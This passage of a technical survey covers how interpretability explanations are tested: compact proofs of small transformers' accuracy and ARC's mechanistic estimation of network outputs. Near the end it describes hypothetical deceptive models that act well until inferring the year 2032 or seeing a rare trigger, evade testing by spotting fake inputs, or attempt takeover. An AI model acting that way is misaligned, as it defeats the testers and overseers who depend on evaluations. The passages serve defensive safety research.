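*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a random network a low bar. A wrong explanation may pass this test by exploiting something the network learned in training. For example, the gender feature needs a direction that switches verbs between singular and plural, which a random network is unlikely to have. The paper therefore also suggests comparing against partly trained networks and networks in which only one block has random weights.

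### Several explanations for one network

A trained network may pass a test for several algorithms, even if every random network fails it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on Boolean functions, such as XOR-like combinations of bits, that were small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, several interpretations of a single circuit, several algorithms that aligned with the same network, and different subspaces of the network that aligned with a single algorithm.

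Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two published studies of the same algorithmic task that gave inconsistent explanations of the same model, though both explanations seemed valid.

Knowing which algorithm a network implements would not show where the network represents the algorithm's variables. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a network and an algorithm can have more than one alignment map, much as different steering vectors can have the same effect. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under interventions is not enough to locate each variable. That also requires assigning a separate group of the network's variables to each variable of the algorithm.

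*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two causes of this ambiguity. Sometimes the data are too weak for researchers to choose between explanations, as often happens with probes, and restricting which explanations are allowed helps. In other cases, the network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the behaviour, and researchers need more targeted interventions to tell them apart. In the network that adds three numbers at once, however, the predictions about swapping x + y and about swapping y + z are both correct, but neither result shows that the network computes that partial sum first.

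## Compact proofs of a model's accuracy

Interchange interventions test an explanation on a sample of inputs. Using the explanation to prove something about all inputs is a stricter test. For example, if a network finds the largest of several numbers by attending to it and copying it, someone who knows this should be able to prove that the network is accurate without running it on every input. Gross and colleagues call such proofs compact.

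Jason Gross, the paper's lead author, said in episode 40 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025) that the project began as an attempt to prove things about neural networks. It became mainly a way of grading explanations, because such proofs are hard to find.

### The theorem and its two measures

The task, as in the opening section, is to output the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers that differ only in their random seeds. Each has one attention head, a width of 32 and 8,320 weights, with no MLP or normalization. The models were trained on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible ones, and their average accuracy over all possible sequences is 99.92%.

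A proof consists of a program C and a mathematical argument. The program takes a model's weights and returns a number. The argument establishes that for any weights whatsoever,

C(weights) ≤ accuracy of the model with those weights.

Running C on a trained model then gives a lower bound b on that model's accuracy. The inequality must hold for all weights, so C has to check from the weights that the model attends to the largest number, rather than assume it. A model that works differently gets a low but still valid bound.

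The length of a proof is the number of arithmetic operations that C performs, because the written argument is short in comparison. Time spent studying the model doesn't count, so a compact proof is quick to check but may have taken a long time to find. The tightness is b divided by the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues wrote their arguments on paper, not in a proof assistant, and left rounding errors to future work.

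### How the models find the largest number

Apart from small terms that depend on position, the logits of these models are

direct(t₄) + α₁·copy(t₁) + α₂·copy(t₂) + α₃·copy(t₃) + α₄·copy(t₄),

where t₁ to t₄ are the four numbers and α₁ to α₄ are the attention weights at the last position. The direct path is the skip connection around the attention head.

The attention score rises by about 1.24 when a number increases by 1, almost regardless of the last number. Each number therefore gets e^1.24, or about 3.4, times as much attention as the number just below it. The copy term for a number raises that number's own logit about 22 above the others on average. Copying fails for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, as in roughly 0.01% of sequences. The direct path and the position terms contribute little.

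Sequences of close numbers are the hard cases. For example, in the sequence 50, 49, 49, 49, the 50 gets only 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 53%, of the attention.

### Brute force and pure sequences

Gross and colleagues give the length of the brute-force proof, which runs the model on every sequence, as 2⁴⁷ operations. This looks about a hundred times too high, since a model with 8,320 weights needs roughly 2¹⁶ operations for four tokens, or 2⁴⁰ for all the sequences. Either way, the run takes only about a minute, but each additional number in the sequence multiplies the work by more than 64.

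The cubic proof avoids most of these runs. Consider one wrong answer. Let v(t) be the amount by which copying t raises the wrong answer's logit relative to the correct one's, and let D be the same quantity for the direct path. Each attention weight is a positive number s(t) divided by the sum of all four. Ignoring position, the wrong answer loses exactly when

s(t₁)(v(t₁) + D) + … + s(t₄)(v(t₄) + D) < 0,

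because dividing by a positive sum doesn't change the sign.

For the sequence 50, 20, 10, 30, let M be the combined terms of 50 and 30, and let F(20) and F(10) be the terms of 20 and 10. If M + 2F(20) and M + 2F(10) are both negative, then so is their average, M + F(20) + F(10). The model therefore gets this sequence right if it gets both 50, 20, 20, 30 and 50, 10, 10, 30 right.

The cubic proof checks "pure" sequences, which contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The number of combinations to check therefore grows only with the cube of the vocabulary size, however long the sequence is. The program computes the attention, copy and direct-path tables in advance, so it can check each case in a few operations. The proof takes 2²⁵ operations and certifies 95.3% accuracy on average. Brute force could cover only a few hundred sequences with that many operations.

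Most of the remaining loss comes from what Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation, which gives the components that an explanation leaves out the worst possible values, rather than zeros or averages. If the model still answers correctly, those components can't make it wrong. The cubic proof treats the order of the numbers this way, assuming the worst order for each combination, although order has almost no effect on the real models.

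For longer sequences, the same proof certifies 94.1% accuracy with five numbers, 91.4% with ten and 88.4% with twenty, in under two minutes. Brute force for twenty numbers would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations by the paper's estimate, or 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3.

Estimating accuracy by sampling would still take far less compute. Ten thousand random sequences would typically give an estimate within about 0.06 percentage points of the 99.92% figure. But a sample can miss a rare type of failure, while the proof identifies particular sequences on which the model can't fail.

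### Proofs below cubic cost

The cubic proof goes through every combination of the largest number, the last number and one other. Gross and colleagues also tried 100 sub-cubic strategies, which go through only two of these at a time. For the third, they assume the worst case among all numbers at least a chosen gap below the largest. They count any sequence with a number inside the gap as wrong. About 6% of sequences contain a number exactly one below the largest, so even a small gap lowers the proven accuracy by several percentage points.

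The sub-cubic proofs must also bound sums whose parts share a variable. Suppose that the correct answer's lead is f(x, y) + g(y, z), with these values:

| | y = 1 | y = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| f for x = 1, 2 | 10, 11 | 0, 1 |
| g for z = 1, 2 | −9, −8 | 2, 4 |
| Average of g over z | −8.5 | 3 |
| g minus its average | −0.5, 0.5 | −1, 1 |

The smallest possible lead is 10 − 9 = 1, so the model is always right. Adding the separate minimums of f and g gives a lower bound of 0 − 9 = −9, which is too low to prove any accuracy. The bound is this low because it takes f at y = 2 and g at y = 1, a combination no input produces. The interval bound for the ramp in the opening section failed for the same reason.

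The "mean+diff trick" moves the average of g into f, which works because the average depends only on y. The smallest value of f plus this average is 10 − 8.5 = 1.5, and the smallest remainder of g is −1. The new bound is therefore 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, which is positive and so certifies every case. The bound is valid for any table, but it is tight only if g varies much more with y than with z. Using the trick well therefore requires knowing which components of the model vary with which number.

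The table shows the averages for the main strategies. "Low-rank" proofs replace a matrix with a simple approximation and bound the error.

| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank attention | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
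| Low-rank attention, plain error bound | 2²² | 28.4% | 2¹² |
| Low-rank direct path | 2²¹ | 63.3% | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank direct path, plain error bound | 2²¹ | 0.0003% | 2¹³ |

The mean+diff trick doubles the bound with almost no extra computation. The choice of error bound for the direct path matters even more. The plain bound, which uses only singular values, certifies about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. These are probably the sequences that repeat a single number from 7 to 63, because the proof handles such sequences without the error bound. The actual direct path has entries of about 2.5, far too small to overturn a typical lead of 22, so the drop to 0.0003% comes entirely from the error bound.

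A better error bound starts from the fact that only differences between logits matter. For a row a multiplied by a matrix B,

largest difference within aB ≤ Σₖ |aₖ| · (largest difference within row k of B).

A row of B that adds the same amount to every logit contributes nothing to this bound, however large the amount. This "max row-diff trick" raises the certified accuracy from 0.0003% to 63.3%. The low-rank proofs save no operations here because the vocabulary is only twice the model's width, but they would with a larger vocabulary.

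### Does a better explanation give a better bound?

Gross and colleagues measure how much a proof leaves unexplained by its unexplained dimensionality, the number of values it has to look up rather than derive from the explanation. The brute-force proof looks up 64 logits for each of 64⁴ sequences, or 2³⁰ values in total. The cubic proof mainly needs three 64 × 64 tables, for attention, copying and the direct path. Shorter proofs tend to leave fewer unexplained dimensions.

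The number of "unexplained dimensions" is a rather crude measure. The cubic proof leaves more of them than the model has weights (8,320, or about 2¹³). The number reflects how much a proof enumerates rather than how much about the model remains unknown.

Across all strategies, the proofs that use more of the explanation give worse bounds, because they also compress the model more and the explanation isn't exact. To separate these two effects, the team compared different models under the same type of proof. Several proofs treat the table of attention scores as a rank-one matrix, in which every row is a multiple of a single pattern. The ratio of the table's first two singular values measures how accurate this approximation is, and it averages about 620 across models, with a standard deviation of 130.

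Models with a higher ratio got tighter bounds, but the relationship is modest. For the proof type with the clearest trend, the ratio explains 41% of the variation in tightness, and an increase of one standard deviation goes with a gain of only about 2.6 percentage points. With longer sequences or a larger vocabulary, the ratio explains between 22% and 42% of the variation.

### Structureless noise

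The attention table is a product of four matrices: the embedding, the query matrix, the key matrix and the embedding again. Computing the product and comparing it with a rank-one matrix shows that the error is small. To shorten the proof further by avoiding this multiplication, Gross and colleagues approximated each factor separately and bounded the worst way the four errors could combine, but the resulting bound on accuracy was trivial.

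Each entry of the product is a sum over 32,768 (32³) paths through the three inner dimensions. If the paths contributed errors of equal size and random sign, their sum would typically be about 181 (√32,768) times a single error. In the worst case, where all the signs agree, it would be 32,768 times a single error. A proof that doesn't multiply out the matrices has to allow for the worst case unless it shows that the signs can't all agree. In one comparison, the exact error in the attention table was about 1.8, while the bound from treating the factors separately was about 97.

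Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless noise. The leftover parts of the four matrices look random, with no known pattern that a proof could use. The team suspects there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. The composition theorem has a similar problem because it multiplies worst cases from layer to layer, but here the problem arises within a single attention head.

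The team also found no way to bound the copy table without multiplying out its factors, and they connect this to their lack of an explanation for how the factors produce the copying. They may therefore need a better understanding of the mechanism as well as a way to handle noise.

### Modular addition

Gross also told Filan that the nonlinear parts of a network seem to be the hardest to compress. The models above have no MLP. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied one-layer transformers with 512 ReLU units, trained to add two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Attention was fixed in these models, so the MLP did most of the computation.

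Earlier research had found that such models represent a number a by cos(ka) and sin(ka) for a few frequencies k, each a multiple of 2π/59. The MLP receives waves in k(a + b)/2 and produces waves in k(a + b). Researchers had established this doubling of the frequency by running the MLP on every input.

Yip and colleagues explain how the MLP doubles the frequency. Each unit has a phase φ at its input and almost exactly twice that phase at its output. With the phases spread evenly around the circle, adding up the units approximates an integral:

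∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3)·cos(k(a + b − c)).

The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each unit contributes the area of one rectangle under the curve, as in basic numerical integration.

We can bound the error of this approximation using only the widths of the rectangles, their distances from the units' phases and the maximum slope of the curve. None of these depends on a, b or c, so a single pass over the units bounds the error for all inputs. The table gives the relative errors for the four frequencies of the main model.

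| Frequency (× 2π/59) | Actual error | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The bounds cover the nonlinear part of ReLU, |x|/2, and are 11 to 16 times too large. Yip and colleagues count any relative error below 1 as non-vacuous. Their naive bound of 0.85 is a fairer threshold, and the proved bounds are below that too. The proof doesn't account for gaps in one part of the circle offsetting crowding in another.

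These bounds apply to the MLP's output, not to the model's accuracy. For a single frequency, the right answer has a cosine of 1 and the closest wrong answer has a cosine of 0.994, a difference far too small to distinguish them with an error of 48%. The model distinguishes them by combining several frequencies.

The explanation also holds for many other models. Of 151 models with different seeds, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in all units. Each frequency in each of these 100 models counts as one case. In 82% of the cases, the actual errors were all below 0.1, and the median bound in those cases was 0.40.

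The analysis also explained why the logits fit a formula without the factor |cos(k(a − b)/2)| better than the formula from earlier research, which includes it (R² of 0.98 instead of 0.86). Under the earlier formula, the model should perform poorly when this factor is near zero. Yip and colleagues found that most units also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which favours the right answer exactly where the main wave is weak.

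### Group operations

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applied compact proofs to two competing explanations of how networks with one hidden layer combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, and so 14,400 pairs. Chughtai and colleagues argued in 2023 that the networks multiply matrices that represent the rearrangements. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that the networks instead sort the rearrangements into classes called cosets.

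Wu and colleagues found a structure that both accounts had missed. The weights correspond to a set of points that the rearrangements permute, for example five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. A circuit uses one unit, or a few that act as one, for each pair of points. In an ideal network of this form, a candidate answer's score depends only on how it differs from the correct answer, so one forward pass determines the accuracy on all 14,400 input pairs.

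Their program turns this explanation into a bound in four steps:

1. Build the ideal network that the explanation describes.
2. Compute the lead of the correct answer in the ideal network.
3. For each pair of inputs, bound how far the logits of the real network differ from the ideal ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead exceeds this difference.

A wrong explanation can't produce a false bound, because it leads to an ideal network far from the real one, so few pairs pass the last step.

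The proof certified at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 trained networks, taking an average of 0.75 seconds compared with 2.20 for brute force. The saving is small here but grows in proportion to the number of rearrangements. Most bounds were either near 100% or exactly 0%. Examining the failures revealed that a different 45 networks deviated from the explanation, for instance because some pairs of points had no unit. The average bound was practically zero for these networks and 91.7% for the other 55.

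The coset explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this is only weak evidence against the explanation, since a different way of turning it into a proof might have worked better. The coset observations are correct, but they leave too many weights undetermined, and the proof has to assume the worst case for those.

A tight bound, however, is strong evidence for an explanation, stronger than interventions provide. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions that Stander and colleagues had used to support the coset explanation, this time on a network for which that explanation can't be true, and the results still seemed to support it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no new bounds but reach a similar view from the philosophy of science. They compare compact proofs with clustering, sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis, and consider the proofs promising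 because they take account of many of the qualities of a good explanation.

### From toy models to language models

In all of these studies, researchers worked out a new proof by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this step. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of all layers at once, so a single list of active features describes the whole computation on a given text. The proof would proceed as follows:

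1. Store the active features for every token in a dataset.
2. Reconstruct the last layer's activations directly from these features, which gives the loss that the model would have if the crosscoder were perfect.
3. Bound the crosscoder's error layer by layer, with a Lipschitz constant for each layer.

The proof can be shorter than running the model only if each layer processes the features separately, so that results for single features can be reused across texts. ReLU prevents this. If two features contribute 1 and −1 to a unit, its output is ReLU(0) = 0, but the separate outputs add up to ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) = 1. The proposed proof keeps only the strongest feature at each unit and counts the others as error.

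In TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total input from features at a typical unit. A training penalty on the other features raised its share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 80% with a 20% increase. In the second layer, keeping only the strongest feature preserved 63% of the crosscoder's performance with a moderate penalty and 10% without one.

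The bound for the full model is still vacuous. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes the bounds within a single MLP layer as non-vacuous, but its evidence is the strongest feature's share, which isn't a bound on the model's loss. The paper gives explicit error terms for MLP layers but only an initial version of them for attention, and it leaves normalization to future work. Even a successful proof of this kind would cover only the texts in the stored dataset.

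Automated proofs could still be a useful target for AI systems that do interpretability research. Gross cites an early OpenAI project in which one language model labelled the neurons of another. It is hard to judge how far to trust such labels. If the system had to produce a proof instead, anyone could grade its work by the proof's length and bound, and an explanation that was only plausible would not raise the grade.

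### Is noise a permanent obstacle?

Gross and colleagues give reasons for both answers. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why errors don't compound, which would mean that some worst-case proofs will always be long. But they also argue that difficulties with proofs reflect difficulties in understanding networks, and they expect bounds to improve as interpretability does.

The results on group operations support the more optimistic view for small networks, since a correct explanation was usually enough to prove a bound near 100%. But these networks have only one hidden layer, so errors have little chance to compound. The closest evidence for deeper networks is the vacuous result on TinyStories, which could be due to noise, the poor fit of current crosscoders, or the crude rule of keeping one feature per unit.

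In the interview with Filan, Gross said that he had not yet met a "fundamental total obstacle" to scaling proofs up. He distinguished two sources of noise. Some noise has no function anywhere in the network, and further training might remove it. The rest comes from circuits that matter for other tasks, so removing it would damage the model.

To handle this remaining noise, Gross suggests replacing random arrangements of directions with systematic ones. In a high-dimensional space, a large number of random directions are almost certainly close to perpendicular to each other, so features stored along them interfere little. But proving this for a particular set requires comparing every pair, and a much faster general method would solve open problems in theoretical computer science. If the directions followed a known pattern, a short argument could cover all the pairs at once.

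Both remedies change the network, so the proof would apply to the modified model and not the original. That is acceptable if the modified model performs as well and developers are willing to deploy it. The alternative is to keep the original network and average over the noise instead of taking the worst case.

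## Mechanistic estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, averages over noise instead of proving worst-case bounds. Like compact proofs, its methods work from a network's weights, but they produce a best guess that can be wrong.

### The presumption of independence

Mathematicians have long made such guesses about questions they can't settle. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime. If the primality of n and of n + 2 were independent, there would be about 6,250 pairs of primes below a million that differ by 2. But they are related, because if n is odd, so is n + 2, which doubles the estimate. If n is not a multiple of 3, then n + 2 is a multiple of 3 half the time instead of a third of the time, which lowers the estimate by a quarter. Correcting for every prime in this way gives about 8,250 pairs,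 and the true number is 8,169.

*Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes the general rule of estimating the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y, unless we know of a specific relation between X and Y. Arguments that use this rule are called heuristic arguments. A newly discovered relation can change their conclusions, whereas a valid proof stays valid whatever else we learn. The paper leaves open whether any general algorithm can make all the sensible estimates of this kind without also accepting spurious ones.

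Structureless noise ruins some compact proofs but would hardly affect a mechanistic estimate. In the worst case, which a proof must allow for, the total of n small terms grows in proportion to n, but if their signs are independent it typically grows only in proportion to √n. For 10,000 terms of size 0.001, the worst-case total is 10 and the typical total is about 0.1.

Now suppose we notice that the terms come in groups of g that share a sign. The typical total becomes √(ng) × 0.001, which is 1 for groups of 100. If all the terms share a sign, g = n and the total is 10, the worst case. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on how well we know the relations between the terms.

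### The matching sampling principle

An estimate without an error bound has to be judged by some other standard, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares it with random sampling. Averaging a model's output over N random inputs gives an expected squared error of V/N, where V is the variance of the output. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) introduced the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well with the same amount of compute. The estimator receives the network's weights and an explanation of their structure, whose length is at most proportional to the number of weights.

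So far, nothing prevents the explanation from simply containing the answer. The formal version prevents this by splitting the input into a context c and a remainder x. The estimator has to predict the average output over x for a randomly chosen c, and a short explanation cannot contain the answer for every c.

"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but an example conveys the idea. Suppose a network reads n bits, and the explanation gives no reason to expect an average output other than 0. The estimator then checks 100 inputs, and the output is 1 each time. Sampling would put the average at about 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, because the explanation gives no structural reason for the unchecked inputs to behave like the checked ones. For the estimator to return 1 from these checks, the explanation would have to show why the output is always 1.

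Knowing a network's structure can also give a far better estimate than sampling. Suppose that an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the structure shows that they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate this directly, while a few million are enough to estimate the probabilities of the three conditions. But if the conditions always occur together, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, and an estimate that assumes independence is too low by a factor of a trillion.

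ARC also conjectured that mechanistic estimators can always do at least slightly better than sampling. The squared error of sampling with N samples is proportional to 1/N, so adding up the errors for N = 1, 2, 3, … gives a sum that grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always keeps the corresponding sum finite, which amounts to a logarithmic speed-up. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report several problems where this is possible, including estimating how often a random logical formula is true. They also report a counterexample, found by an internal OpenAI model, that disproves the general conjecture. It does not disprove the matching sampling principle, which only requires mechanistic estimators to do as well as sampling.

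### Wide random networks

The most developed test of the principle concerns MLPs with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate such a network's average output over Gaussian inputs without running it on any of them.

For a single unit this is easy. If x₁ and x₂ are independent standard Gaussian variables, then z = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ is also a standard Gaussian, and the average of ReLU(z) is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The second layer is harder because ReLU outputs are never negative, so they aren't Gaussian. But each unit in a wide network adds up hundreds of them, and such sums are nearly Gaussian.

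The method keeps track of the remaining deviation with cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a Gaussian distribution and measure how far a distribution departs from one. After choosing a maximum order K, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Start with the input's cumulants. All the variances are 1 and everything else is 0.
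2. At each weight matrix, compute the new cumulants from the old ones. This step is exact.
3. At each ReLU layer, replace ReLU with a truncated series of polynomials, compute the new cumulants up to order K, and drop the rest.
4. After the last layer, return the means.

Dropping the higher cumulants is a form of the presumption of independence, since it ignores relations among more than K activations. The covariance between two different units is typically of order 1/√n in a network of width n, so high powers of it are negligible, but a unit's variance doesn't shrink with width. The algorithm therefore separately handles terms in which the same unit appears more than once. When Wu and colleagues removed this refinement and a related one, the error no longer fell as the networks got wider.

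With both refinements, the squared error is proportional to 1/nᴷ for networks of a fixed depth. Sampling needs about n²/ε² operations to reach a squared error of ε², and the best version of the algorithm needs about n/ε², if ε² is at most of order 1/n². The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and the experiments used ReLU.

At a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they fell behind sampling at K = 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but operations that hardly affect the count take up most of the running time in the current code.

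Wu and colleagues don't know whether mechanistic estimates can match sampling for very deep networks, or for narrow ones when the required error is very small. To encourage better methods, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) organized a contest with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), ARC acknowledges that the existing methods "break down as the depth grows".

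The first phase of the contest used networks with 32 layers of width 256. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the best methods tended to be variations on sampling. The organizers then switched to 16 layers of width 1,024 to make methods based on cumulants more competitive. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a contestant's survey written with help from a language model, reports that the advantage of the third-order method fell from a factor of 46 at depth 4 to 1.3 at depth 32. The leading contestants had not yet published their methods, so the survey can't show whether any of them had found a better mechanistic approach.

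Trained networks are a bigger problem, because training creates relations between weights that random weights don't have. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares the result for random networks to part of the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to follow a network through training, which Hilton expects to be much harder. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates get worse once the weights are no longer random.

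### AlgZoo

*AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, meant as test cases for mechanistic estimates. ARC has closely examined three of them, all recurrent networks whose task is to give the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They update a few hidden units after each number.

| Parameters | Hidden units | Length of sequence | Accuracy | Does ARC understand it? |
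|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | Yes |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | No |

In a sequence of two numbers, x₀ and x₁, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC built an ideal version of the smallest network by hand. Its hidden units end up as ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). Its scores for the two positions are x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁, so the smaller number always gets the higher score.

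In the trained version, the difference between the scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with different positive coefficients in each of six regions. In four regions, it is enough to know which coefficient is larger. In the other two, the coefficients need to be equal, and they match to within about one part in 2,048. This mismatch tilts the boundary between the two answers, giving an estimated error rate of 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision.

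ARC uses surprise accounting to decide whether such an explanation is complete. This method measures in bits how much coincidence remains. A check that could have gone either way adds 1 bit, and finding two numbers equal to within one part in 2¹¹ adds 11. For the smallest network, checking the signs and sizes of the weights adds 14 bits, the comparisons in four regions add 4, and the two near-equalities add 22. The total also includes any surprise left in the accuracy given the explanation, which here is almost none.

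ARC considers a network fully understood if the total, here 40 bits, is no larger than the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting its weights. It judges 40 bits of optimization plausible for this network but didn't measure the actual amount. That amount can't exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights. Checking a much deeper network region by region would take far too many checks to pass this test.

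For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, and its accuracy estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling. The 432-parameter network has too many regions for this approach. ARC worked out approximately what five of the network's 16 hidden units compute. Several of these units hold the largest number seen so far, leaving out one position. This is useful because leaving out the largest number makes the second-largest the new maximum. ARC used this principle to build a network by hand, which has 22 hidden units and reaches 99% accuracy.

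This still doesn't explain the trained network. Most of the other 11 units have dense connections that ARC has not untangled, and the approximation errors grow for the more complex units. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. A commenter on Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) reports having computed the accuracy exactly, but keeps the code private. The reported value agrees with a sampled one to six decimal places, which would be unlikely for a calculation independent of the sample unless the sample contained more than a hundred billion sequences.

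### Estimating rare outputs

Sampling is hard to match on tiny networks, but a replacement would be useful because sampling misses failures too rare to appear in the sample. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, imagines a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Testers could give it newspaper articles with false dates, but a capable model might detect inconsistencies and identify the test. The failure could have a probability below one in a billion during testing and become common in 2032.

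An estimate from the weights wouldn't require an input that triggers the failure. Testers could randomize details they can't fake convincingly, such as the president's name. If the method found that the model misbehaves when three particular neurons fire together, it could estimate how often they do, even if no test had activated all three at once.

Hilton's team tested several methods on transformers with one to four layers and roughly a million parameters. The inputs were random tokens, and the "catastrophe" was the model ranking a particular token first, which had a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model.

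The best methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common and then weights them to correct for the change. If an input is 100,000 times as likely under the new distribution as under the original one, it counts as 1/100,000 of a sample. These methods use gradients to choose the new distribution, but Hilton still counts them as black-box.

The best white-box method splits each sample's activations just before the unembedding into two uncorrelated parts, then recombines parts from different samples. This turns 100,000 samples into 10 billion combinations, and sorting makes them fast to evaluate. The method assumes that the two parts are independent. It did worse than importance sampling but better than simple sampling.

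White-box methods have since done better on random networks. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in their four-layer networks with a threshold, so that the output was 1 only for unusually large activations. With about the same computation as 5,695 samples, the third-order method estimated probabilities of about one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. With that many samples, simple sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below one in 5,695. The third-order method remained more accurate than every alternative down to probabilities nearly 100 times smaller than that.

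*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how ARC hopes to use such estimates. An algorithm would monitor a model's training, detect new structure and pass it to the estimator as advice. The estimator would compute the probability of a catastrophic failure, and developers would then train the model to reduce that probability.

### What kind of guarantee this is

The theorems about random networks bound the squared error on average over the choice of weights, so at most 1% of random networks can have a squared error more than 100 times the average. But they don't bound the error of any given network, and a trained network's weights aren't drawn at random.

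Someone who chooses the weights can defeat an estimator that tracks cumulants only up to order K. Suppose K random signs are independent, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and one more sign equals their product. Any K of these K + 1 signs are independent of each other, so the cumulants up to order K are the same as if all K + 1 were independent. The estimator therefore estimates that the product of all K + 1 signs averages 0, but it is always 1. ARC likewise doesn't expect cumulants to be enough for networks with adversarially chosen output weights, because the important cumulants may be of high order.

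The explanation is supposed to reveal such relations, but the estimator does not check it. A wrong explanation can therefore lead to a wrong estimate, whereas in a compact proof it leads only to a weak bound. ARC has considered requiring explanations that the estimator can check, but this would multiply the estimator's running time by the number of parameters, making it too slow for a large model.

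ARC instead proposes producing the explanation during training, with an algorithm that observes each step and takes about as long as the training itself. ARC conjectures that, averaged over the random choices made in training, the resulting estimate is at least as accurate as sampling. This would be a statistical guarantee, like a generalization bound, but ARC has not yet established it for realistic networks.

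### Doubts about the agenda

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) why he became sceptical. One problem is that a language model knows many facts that have no deeper explanation in its weights, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". An algorithm that searches for explanations has to divide its limited capacity between these memorized facts and the mechanisms that matter for safety. He considers this problem crucial and "extremely hard". One reply is that networks trained on purely computational tasks, such as those in AlgZoo, form a clean subproblem, where failures can't be blamed on unexplainable facts. That makes progress easier to judge but doesn't solve the problem for language models.

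Matolcsi also objects that a scheming model could wait for an astronomically unlikely signal, such as the factors of a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. A correct estimate of the probability of failure would then be practically zero, and training against it would achieve nothing. Hilton suggests that an estimator might accept a distribution that testers can describe but not sample from, for example all inputs that contain such a signal. But the testers would first have to think of the right kind of signal.

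Paul Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 and planned to spend the following six months mainly on this research. The goal is to explain why networks perform well in training, use the explanations to predict how they will behave in new situations, and use the predictions to define a better training objective. Christiano describes the plan as two bets. He thinks the first, that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, is very likely to be true. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding explanations is not much harder than finding the phenomena. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and thinks that if the approach fails, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

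Commenters on Christiano's announcement asked how a calculation from weights could detect misalignment, which depends on what people want. Christiano replied that one would use the estimator to find the probability that an investigation of an incident would uncover something badly wrong. The estimator would never report that a model is "trying" to take over, but this probability should rise sharply if the model attempts a takeover. The approach doesn't cover takeovers that investigators would miss, and Christiano acknowledges that ARC has no complete answer for those.

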